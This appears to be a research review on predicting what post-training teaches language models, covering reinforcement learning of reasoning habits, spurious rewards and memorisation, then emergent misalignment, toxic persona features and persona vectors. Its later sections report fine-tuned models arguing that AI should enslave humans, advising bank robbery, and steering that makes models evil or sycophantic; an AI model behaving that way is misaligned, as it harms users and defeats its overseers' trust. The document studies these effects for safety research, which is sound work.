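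Both models started with similarly low scores and received 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, with four attempts at each problem. After about 30 steps, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. It finished at about 60% accuracy, and Llama at about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviors in the models' answers: checking intermediate results, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before training, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama-3.2-3B and even Llama-3.1-70B, which is over 20 times Qwen's size. As Qwen improved during training, it checked and backtracked more, while Llama did little of either throughout.

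### Giving Llama the habits

Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the habits caused the difference. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a step they call priming. Every set of solutions contained backtracking, alone or with other habits. Primed Llama models improved substantially during reinforcement learning, and the best matched or exceeded Qwen.

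Priming Llama only with solutions that reached wrong answers worked just as well as priming it with correct ones. Llama stayed at about 30% to 35% after priming on two control sets, one with empty reasoning and one padded with placeholder tokens, so extra length didn't explain the gain.

When the priming examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning increased checking and backtracking but reduced the other two. A forecaster would therefore need to know which habits help with the task as well as which ones the model has.

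The control sets contained no worked arithmetic, so Llama could have benefited from Claude's arithmetic rather than from the habits. In a second experiment, Gandhi and colleagues sorted mathematical web pages by whether they showed the habits, then had a larger Qwen model rewrite both groups as questions, reasoning and answers. They continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other. Llama then matched Qwen in reinforcement learning after training on the text with the habits, but improved only a little after training on the other text. Both groups contained mathematics and were rewritten by the same model, so the habits are the most likely cause of the difference.

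These interventions are stronger evidence than the retrospective comparisons of circuits because they show how changing a property of the starting model affects later training. But they involved only one game and small models, and they don't show how often a habit must appear before reinforcement learning can build on it.

### Rewards that carry no information

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model already does, it may not always need an accurate reward. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba had trained specially for mathematics. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before the experiment. The table shows its gain after 300 training steps with each kind of reward.

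| Reward | What earns it | Gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer that the starting model often gives | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Other families rarely gained from the uninformative rewards. OLMo2-7B improved substantially only with correct ones, and random rewards made Llama3.1-8B-Instruct worse.

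The gain from random rewards is the hardest result to explain. The training algorithm, GRPO, scores each attempt relative to its group's average, so rewards assigned by coin flip penalise right answers as often as they reinforce them. The gain therefore can't come from most of the rewarded answers happening to be right.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, the rule blocks updates that push the probability further beyond the limit but allows those that bring it back. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token whose probability starts at 0.5. Its limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and random updates tend to bring it back from either side. A token that starts at 0.85 can't cross its upper limit of 1.02, so it can only be brought back from below the lower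 one. Random rewards would therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most.

Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers to MATH500, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers in words alone. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers containing code to 95.6%. Across the different rewards, 58.3% of the model's improvement came from questions on which it switched from words to code.

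Shao and colleagues also tested the effect of code directly by making models begin each answer by announcing that they would use Python. Without any training, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 15.0 points and lowered that of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92.2% of its answers but was more accurate without it, and almost all its improvement from training came from questions on which it switched from code to words. How often a model writes code is therefore a poor predictor of how training will affect it, unless one also measures whether code makes its answers more accurate.

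Qwen's use of code doesn't fully explain its gains. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from answers containing Python, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but rewarding incorrect answers still produced the full gain on MATH500.

The low starting score also makes the gains look more impressive than they are. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post on the same project, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH500 score by 19.4% without training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat a prompt containing a few solved examples. Wu and colleagues found that removing the chat template, the markers that usually surround a user's message, greatly improved the model's score before reinforcement learning. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought the model up to that score.

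### Were the answers already memorised?

Wu and colleagues also suspected that Qwen had seen the test questions in pretraining. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 question. From that alone, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the questions exactly and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of questions, Qwen completed none exactly and answered 2.0% correctly.

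They then generated random arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on these with correct rewards, but random rewards gave unstable results and no reliable gain. Shao and colleagues' own results were similar on AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data. Correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

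Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both clipping and memorisation as explanations. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in their runs, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without it. Random rewards also helped a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. In one unclipped run, its MATH500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% before training became unstable. They propose that stronger models gain more because they produce fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. But they acknowledge that both the original Llama and R1 show signs of having seen MATH500, so this result doesn't rule out memorisation.

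*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that memorisation is not the whole explanation. They trained saved checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems. At one checkpoint, shortly after mid-training began, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from a starting level of 13.5%. But only four of the eight runs produced the large gains, and the average gain exceeded 10 points at just three of the 12 mid-training checkpoints.

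*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, describes the dispute as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Memorisation probably explains much of Qwen's gain on MATH500, but it can't explain OLMo's gains on new problems.

### Equal scores, unequal gains

Mao and colleagues' checkpoints also allow a cleaner comparison than Qwen and Llama, because they share an architecture and a pretraining run. Two of the checkpoints each scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems before reinforcement learning. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%. A model's score before reinforcement learning can therefore be a very poor predictor of what it will learn.

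One possible explanation is that the second checkpoint produced better answers to learn from. To test this kind of explanation, Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from early mid-training, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. They ran each combination 16 times.

| Source of the answers | Average gain, end of pretraining | Average gain, early mid-training |
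|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Early mid-training | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later checkpoint gained more from either set, so differences in the sampled answers can't fully explain its advantage. But a forecast still might not need internals, because the two checkpoints may have assigned different probabilities to the same stored answers, and a researcher could measure them without examining activations.

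### How few examples or weights are enough

The number of training examples can understate how hard reasoning is to teach. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single problem, a method introduced by Wang and colleagues in 2025, its MATH500 score rose by 26.0 points, close to the 29.1 points from the full dataset. But the same method often failed to help models outside the Qwen family. Training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, so most of its gain from the single problem probably had little to do with what that problem taught.

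Small sets of demonstrations can work too. In early 2025, the LIMO and s1 projects fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 and 1,000 worked solutions, and both reported more than 56% on AIME 2024. That model had already been through Alibaba's post-training, and LIMO's examples helped an older Qwen model far less. The number of examples is also a poor measure of how much they contain, since one long solution may demonstrate many steps and several habits.

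The number of weights changed in training is another measure of how easily a model learns something. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) taught models only by setting weights to zero. Their method learns which weights to delete in one matrix of each feed-forward layer and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. In the reinforcement learning runs below, it deleted fewer than 0.05% of the model's weights.

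| Starting model | Before training | Full fine-tuning | Deleting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-1B-Instruct | 1.2% | 60.5% | 54.4% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 60.3% | 83.2% | 83.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.2% | 51.9% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.4% | 58.4% | 58.5% |

The Llama scores are for GSM8K, and the Qwen scores are averages over six sets of mathematics problems. Deletion scored lower than full fine-tuning on the smallest models but matched it on the largest. It also did less damage to other abilities. In the Llama runs, accuracy on earlier tasks stayed within one point of the starting model's, while other methods lost up to 5.4 points.

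The large Llama gains show that Llama isn't generally resistant to reinforcement learning. The models that gained were instruction-tuned and learned school mathematics from correct rewards, whereas Gandhi and colleagues trained a base model on a search game.

A change to few weights can still add a lot of information. For the 8B Llama, the compressed list of deletions takes 8.4 megabytes, over 15,000 times the size of the short program with which Vergara-Browne and colleagues raised a larger model's GSM8K score. The deletions also don't identify a unique reasoning circuit, because many different small changes are enough. Training a random 0.05% of the 8B model's weights reached 83.1%, and a rank-1 adapter reached 83.4%.

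### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

All these cheap gains could mean that reinforcement learning only makes a model use abilities it already has. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average pass@1 has risen from 16% to 45%. But with 100 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves A and has an 87% chance of solving B, so its average pass@100 is about 93%. The trained model's average pass@100 is only 50%, because training made it more reliable on A but unable to solve B.

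Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reported this pattern across several model families and training algorithms. They concluded that the base models already contained all of the trained models' reasoning paths, and that training reduced the range of problems the models could solve. Part of the base models' advantage at large k may be luck, because the test usually checks only the final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time.

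*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes this limit to problems the model never solves, which give standard training nothing to reinforce. A curriculum, which chooses and orders problems to suit the model's progress, is one way to make some of those problems useful for training.

Training for longer on more varied problems can also help. Later in 2025, Liu and colleagues at Nvidia used a method called ProRL to train a small distilled reasoning model for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt, and it tended to improve most where the starting model was weakest.

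More recent results also contradict a general limit. Lu and colleagues compared models before and after deletion training at every k up to 128. At k = 128, the 8B Llama rose from 95.3% to 99.6% on GSM8K, and Qwen2.5-7B rose from 74.0% to 80.1% on its six benchmarks. But as with the facts that Gekhman and colleagues classed as Unknown, even 128 failures don't prove that an ability was absent.

Controlled tasks make it easier to tell whether a skill is new, because researchers decide what the model learns first. Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a Llama model some invented operations on text strings, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to apply two in succession. The model could then combine more than two, which it had never practised.

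The 2025 limit therefore applies to particular training runs, not to reinforcement learning in general. Whether a composed skill counts as new is partly a matter of definition. For forecasting, it matters more that training may teach a model to combine skills it already has into one the base model almost never shows. Counting how often the base model shows the combined skill would not predict this, but testing the component skills separately might.

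### What internals could add

Researchers can forecast what post-training will easily teach a base model just by sampling its answers and counting the habits that appear. This works badly for a habit that never appears, because the model may lack it entirely or may need only a little priming. Researchers could take several base models that rarely backtrack, look for internal directions like the backtracking direction in Llama-3.1-8B, and test whether those directions predict how many priming examples each model needs.

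Internals might also help separate reasoning from memory. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) copied activations from a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with spurious rewards into the original model. Copying the output of feed-forward layers up to layer 20 often restored the trained model's correct answers, but the effect dropped sharply at layer 21. Llama showed no such pattern. Strengthening or weakening particular neurons in these layers of the trained Qwen model raised or lowered its accuracy on questions it had probably memorised.

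Yan and colleagues found this mechanism only after training, so it isn't yet a way to predict what training will do. They also counted a question as memorised if the model answered it wrongly before training and correctly afterwards, which could include questions it had learned to solve by reasoning. Truncating questions, as Wu and colleagues did, is a simpler way to detect memorisation, and it works on the base model.

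OLMo's public checkpoints would allow a stricter test of forecasts based on model internals. A researcher could choose checkpoints with equal accuracy, measure their internals and their pass@k, and use each measurement to predict the gains before running the same reinforcement learning on all of them. Differences in starting accuracy then couldn't explain a successful prediction.

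## Why narrow bad examples produce broadly bad behaviour

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad behaviour in one narrow area starts to behave badly in many others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model argued that AI should enslave humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts failed to predict this effect in a pre-registered survey.

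The methods that help forecast reasoning habits are of little use here. A well-trained assistant rarely recommends robbing a bank, so sampling its answers doesn't reveal the risk. The reward formula doesn't help either, because it treats each prompt separately, and we want to know how training on code changes answers about money.

Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that researchers at Imperial College London also produced broad misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports, at higher rates than with insecure code. But the apparent intent behind the examples matters. When Betley and colleagues gave the insecure code a benign purpose, such as teaching security, the model did not become broadly misaligned. Broad misalignment also differs from an ordinary loss of refusals. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on insecure code typically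 still refuse openly harmful requests, whereas models trained to comply with such requests don't show the same broad misalignment.

### A toxic persona feature

One explanation is that the base model has already learned to represent malicious characters, and that narrow training makes the assistant more like them. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for such representations in GPT-4o. They first generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct or incorrect answers. Incorrect answers in any of the areas made the model broadly misaligned, but correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

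To find the cause, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from the middle layer of the base model behind GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) explains this choice by the hypothesis that the features important for generalisation form during pretraining. The SAE had 2.1 million features, and the researchers narrowed these down in three steps:

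1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning on incorrect answers, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most.
2. They added each of these features to the original model's activations, and subtracted it from those of the misaligned models. They kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
3. They read the pretraining documents that activated each of the ten most strongly.

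The feature with the largest effect responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned. Subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, almost completely in the one trained on insecure code but less in the one trained on bad legal advice. Several of the other nine features represented sarcasm.

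In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. They also searched a million web documents from a pretraining dataset for text connected with these features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

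The toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model that Wang and colleagues examined from every aligned one. It could also serve as an early warning, because its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training answers were bad, while the misalignment score on the test prompts was still 0%. Misalignment appeared in the score when 25% of the health answers, or 75% of the code answers, were bad.

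This is an early warning, but not a forecast from the base model. The feature comes from the base model, but the researchers chose it because its activation rose in models that were already misaligned, and each warning requires a completed fine-tuning run. The models trained on 5% bad data did not later become misaligned, and the warning was that more data of the same kind would misalign a model. A forecast would have to show, before any fine-tuning, that bad car advice activates this feature and that, for example, bad spelling does not.

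### Lost safety training

In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) offers a rival explanation that doesn't involve villainous characters. He argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes the alignment that earlier post-training gave the model. If so, the base model matters because its behaviour returns once the safety training is gone.

Wang and colleagues found that after supervised fine-tuning on bad advice, a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the misalignment can't come only from undoing safety training. But when they used reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers, versions of the reasoning model o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than those with it. They suggest that the starting model's behaviour matters more when training uses the model's own answers,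 as we would expect from the reward formula.

Erosion also predicts that a misaligned model will come to resemble its base model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) scored the answers of three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for harmlessness, where 100 means entirely harmless. The table shows five of the test questions.

| Subject of the question | Base model | Instruction-tuned model | After training on insecure code |
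|---|---|---|---|
| The model's wish | 89.8 | 100.0 | 77.8 |
| Being bored | 97.4 | 100.0 | 83.0 |
| Making quick money | 86.6 | 97.1 | 79.8 |
| Gender roles | 77.7 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Having had enough of a husband | 67.9 | 99.1 | 93.7 |

On the first three questions, the misaligned model was more harmful than the base model, and on the last two it kept most of what post-training had taught it. Simply reverting to the base model would produce neither result. The comparison is imperfect because base models don't follow instructions well and the researchers had to give this one the questions in a different format. Erosion of post-training may still contribute, since Vetter and colleagues found that misalignment training suppresses features related to safety and the assistant's identity.

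### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use the idea of characters to describe post-training in general. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the persona users mainly interact with.

Formally, *The Persona Selection Model* treats training as a change in probabilities. In this account, pretraining teaches "a distribution over personas", including competing hypotheses about what the Assistant is like. Training on an input x with an output y gives more weight to hypotheses under which the Assistant would answer x with y, and less to the others. The result is still a distribution, so different conversations can bring out different personas. The way to predict what the system will do is then to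 ask what the Assistant would do. Marks and colleagues don't claim that this explains everything a model does, that post-training can't teach new abilities, or that the Assistant is one consistent character.

On this account, an assistant that slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious, subversive or sarcastic than one that writes secure code. Training on such code raises the probability the model assigns to the Assistant having these traits, which affect its answers on every subject. If the user asks for insecure code for a benign purpose, writing it indicates only that the Assistant follows instructions, which would explain why training on these examples does not produce broadly bad behaviour.

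In a LessWrong discussion of *The Persona Selection Model*, one commenter objects that the account could have explained the opposite result equally well. If the model trained on insecure code had stayed harmless, the explanation could have been that most people who write such code are careless rather than malicious. The commenter would therefore give more weight to surprising predictions made in advance. A co-author replies that the vulnerabilities in the training data look egregious, and that it is harder to reinterpret another experiment, in which a model trained to use archaic bird names answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The commenter concedes that this result is harder to dismiss.

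A small calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. If training worked like exact updating on evidence, then

odds of malice after training = odds before × [P(y₁|x₁, malicious) / P(y₁|x₁, careless)] × … × [P(yₙ|xₙ, malicious) / P(yₙ|xₙ, careless)]

Suppose malicious programmers are rare enough that the odds of a malicious Assistant against a careless one start at 1 to 1,000, but the malicious one is 1% more likely to give each insecure answer. A thousand examples then multiply the odds by 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, which brings them to 21 to 1 in favour of malice. If the careless one is instead 1% more likely to give each answer, the same examples all but rule out malice. The prediction therefore depends on differences too small for anyone to judge by reading the code.

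However, these differences should be measurable before training. A researcher could give the base model descriptions of different kinds of writer, record the probability it assigns to each answer in the dataset under each description, and see which description makes the answers most probable. The persona selection model could then be used to forecast the effects of training, though the forecast would use output probabilities rather than activations.

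### Why the general rule is easier to learn

A malicious persona explains how bad behaviour could spread, but not why the model doesn't learn to give bad advice only on medical questions. The training examples fit both that narrow rule and a broader rule of behaving badly on every subject. None of them shows a good answer to a question about another subject, so the setup resembles the experiments in which Lovering and colleagues included no examples that contradicted the shortcut. Something other than fit to the examples must therefore determine which rule the model learns.

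Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue that the general rule is easier to learn than the narrow one. They first showed that a model can learn the narrow rule if training also penalises changes in its answers on other subjects. Compared with this narrow solution, the general solution was more efficient, meaning that it achieved a lower training loss for the same size of change to the model. It was also more stable, meaning that its loss rose less when the researchers perturbed it. The direction representing the general solution also had more influence on the model's predictions on pretraining text than the direction representing the narrow one. This suggests that a general distinction between good and bad conduct is more useful for predicting pretraining text than one that applies only to medicine.

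Zhang and colleagues looked for a less harmful solution another way, by varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training on risky financial advice. None of the schedules produced one. In general, runs that fitted the bad advice better were more harmful. When a run had both a lower training loss and a better harmlessness score than another, its score was at most about two points better on 320 questions designed to test harmfulness.

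Researchers can't use efficiency or stability to predict which solution a model will learn, because they must train both solutions before comparing them. Influence on pretraining text is closer to a usable predictor. If one direction represented misalignment from every dataset, a researcher could obtain it once and test it in other starting models, but researchers disagree about whether such a direction exists.

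### Predicting which questions will go wrong

Even a badly misaligned model answers many questions harmlessly. Zhang and colleagues asked whether a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict which questions it would answer harmfully afterwards. They used two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, fine-tuned on insecure code or risky financial advice, and tested them on the 320 harmfulness questions or on 1,414 ordinary user questions.

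For each question, researchers measured how strongly the model's activations before fine-tuning pointed along each of 150 random directions. They then fitted a linear formula (a lasso, which sets many of its weights to zero) to predict the fine-tuned model's harmlessness scores from these measurements. On held-out questions, the formula explained between 22% and 52% of the variance in scores. Activations from the base model worked about as well as those from the instruction-tuned model. Always guessing the average score gave a typical error of 24 to 27 points, and using the activations reduced this by 3 to 8 points.

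The base model's harmlessness scores had an average correlation of only about 0.3 with those of the misaligned models, so a linear fit on the base model's scores would explain about 9% of the variance. Activations therefore seem to predict much more than the base model's answers do. But the comparison favours the activations, because the researchers fitted many weights to them and none to the answers. The only control they report for the fitted formula is shuffling the scores. This rules out chance, but the wording of a question might still predict the scores as well as the activations do.

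The method is also only partly a forecast, because fitting the formula requires harmlessness scores from the fine-tuned model. Someone has to train that model before the formula can predict the model's answers to other questions. The formula doesn't predict whether a new dataset will cause misalignment.

Even at its best, the formula leaves about half the variance unexplained, and Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the remainder to the training data. Fine-tuning the same starting model on different bad datasets produces different scores on the same questions, so the starting model alone doesn't determine the scores.

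A simpler measurement takes the data into account and needs no fitting. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, calculated how far each test prompt lies from the training data in the starting model's activations:

distance = 1 − cos(a, μ)

Here a is the activation vector for the test prompt, and μ is the average vector for the training prompts. The experiment covered 822 prompts and 12 combinations of model and dataset, using instruction-tuned models from two companies and one non-profit institute. Prompts closer to the training data produced more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07, so these weren't just the prompts that already drew harmful answers.

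That does predict where misalignment will appear, but less well than the correlation suggests. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, and correlated the averages. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual prompts. If the relationship is linear and the remaining variation is independent, a correlation of only 0.23 between single prompts would rise to about 0.73 in groups of 20. They also report the result from the layer that worked best, although many other layers gave similar results.

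Distance failed on finer differences between prompts. Appending a random token or two to a question left its meaning almost unchanged but could greatly change how harmful the answer was. In three models, distance had almost no correlation with these changes (between −0.06 and −0.12). A direction fitted to the misaligned model's scores on other prompts correlated better (0.53 to 0.75), but fitting it again requires a finished training run.

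### How much depends on the data

Li and colleagues use the same experiments to argue against explanations based on a general evil persona. They changed the format of datasets but kept the content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into functions that return that advice. Changing the format reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5% across the models and datasets they tested. We would not expect so large a difference if misalignment depended only on what the examples imply about the assistant's character.

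They also tested whether different datasets misalign a model in the same direction, as Soligo and colleagues had reported in 2025. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code averaged −0.04. They then removed the component along a chosen direction from the activations of the model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the medical direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. A developer who used a direction from one dataset to protect a model trained on another could therefore make that model more misaligned.

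Their third argument compares fine-tuning a model with instructing it to be evil. In four models fine-tuned on insecure code, harmfulness fell with distance from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75. When the researchers told the original models to be evil, the average was −0.08, but the models varied widely. In Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so the two were indistinguishable by this measure. The persona selection model also allows for a persona that appears mainly in familiar contexts, since it doesn't require the Assistant to be consistent. The evidence rules out a complete and uniform switch to an evil character, which is a stronger claim than Marks and colleagues make.

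The task in the bad examples affects where misalignment spreads more than the subject does. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made bad examples for four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising) in each of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport). Misalignment usually spread most to prompts with the same task, even when the subject was different. A model trained to tutor badly in medicine is therefore more likely to tutor badly in sport than the difference in subject would suggest.

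Data that isn't obviously bad can also cause the effect. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers from a chemistry forum and found that even the answers with the most votes caused some broad misalignment, though those with the fewest caused more. This is hard to explain with the persona account, because a popular answer is presumably what a competent helper would write.

Superficial properties of the data can also mislead researchers about how long misalignment lasts. Wang and colleagues removed almost all the misalignment from their insecure-code model by fine-tuning it on 120 examples of secure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first saw an even faster recovery in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Forty examples of good financial advice realigned the model, and it then stayed aligned through a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than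 the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. They studied one model and mainly one subject, so their result doesn't explain every quick recovery, but tests of recovery should use good and bad answers of similar length.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the usual misalignment score changes with the questions, the judge and the thresholds. They tested eight models and 13 datasets on 3,202 prompts covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with almost the same overall rate often misbehaved in very different ways. Forecasting only the overall rate could therefore miss the kinds of bad behaviour a developer most needs to know about. Domingues and colleagues think the cause of emergent misalignment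 is still an open question, because researchers have tested each explanation on different models and data.

### Changing what the model learns in pretraining

Most of this evidence comes from models whose pretraining the researchers didn't control. If the base model determines how far misalignment spreads, changing its pretraining should change the spread, even when all later training stays the same.

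Askin and colleagues tested this in an artificial world. Each prompt is a sequence of steps, and each task is a rule for choosing which steps to repeat in the answer. Every task has two valid answers, such as the last step or the first, and they arbitrarily call one aligned and the other misaligned. They pretrained a small model from scratch, trained it to give the aligned answer everywhere, then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers to one task in one subject area. They counted misalignment as having spread if the model began to give the misaligned answer in other areas.

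As the share of misaligned answers in pretraining rose from 32.5% to 100%, the spread of misalignment to other areas roughly doubled on the hardest task, from about 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, it stayed between 15% and 18%. Pretraining can therefore leave a model more susceptible to this spread even after identical alignment training, but not on every task. In a separate experiment with six tasks, misalignment spread further on tasks that the aligned model performed more accurately, so an ordinary accuracy test before fine-tuning gave some indication of the spread. Neither the aligned nor the misaligned answers in this world are harmful, so the experiments show how a habit generalises but don't test whether villains in the pretraining text matter.

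In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on text that differed in its discussion of AI. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. They then described situations to each model, told it that it was an AI assistant, and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action.

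| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the synthetic documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, and unlike the effect of the bad examples, it extended to situations the documents didn't cover. A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% may reflect weaker preferences as much as a preference for misaligned actions.

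All four models then received the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by preference training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, so ranking these two base models by their choices would have predicted the wrong order after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target.

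Tice and colleagues have released these models, which would allow a direct test of the persona account. A researcher could find the toxic persona feature in each model, predict from the feature's strength how far misalignment will spread, and then fine-tune all four on the same bad medical advice. To be useful, the prediction would have to be more accurate than one based on the choices the models make before fine-tuning.

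## Forecasting changes of character from training data

If narrow training changes the persona behind a model's answers, a developer will want to know how much a particular dataset will change it. The developer usually has both the dataset and the model before training starts, and can therefore measure how the dataset's answers differ, in the model's activations, from the answers the model would have given without the training. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) uses this comparison to forecast changes in traits such as malice and flattery.

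### Building a persona vector

The method starts with the name and a short description of a trait. Anthropic concentrated on "evil", sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up information). An automated pipeline writes some prompts that bring out the trait and others that bring out its opposite. The model answers both kinds, and the persona vector is

v = (average activation in answers with the trait) − (average activation in answers without it)

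In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used the same method with 20 questions and five phrasings of each instruction. They used a judge model to discard answers that were incoherent or didn't follow the instruction, then averaged the activations in one layer over all the tokens of each remaining answer.

Adding a trait's persona vector to a model's activations brings out that trait. With the "evil" vector, for example, the model begins to talk about unethical acts. Researchers found the toxic persona feature by examining models that were already misaligned. A persona vector can instead be computed before any fine-tuning, though someone has to name the trait first.

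Anthropic tested the method on two post-trained models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so its forecasts didn't start from a base model.

### The projection difference

For a prompt x with training answer y, let y′ be the answer the model itself gives before training. If a(x,y) is the average activation over an answer and v has length one, then

projection difference = v·a(x,y) − v·a(x,y′)

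The score for a dataset is the average over its examples. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and evil answers average (5, 5) while harmless ones average (2, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8).

| Dataset | Training answers | Projection | Model's own answers | Projection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice | (4, 3) | 4.8 | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 2.2 |
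| Crime stories | (6, 4) | 6.8 | (7, 3) | 6.6 | 0.2 |

The crime stories project further onto the "evil" vector, but the model would have written similar stories anyway, so training on them should change little. The bad advice has a lower projection but differs more from what the model would have said.

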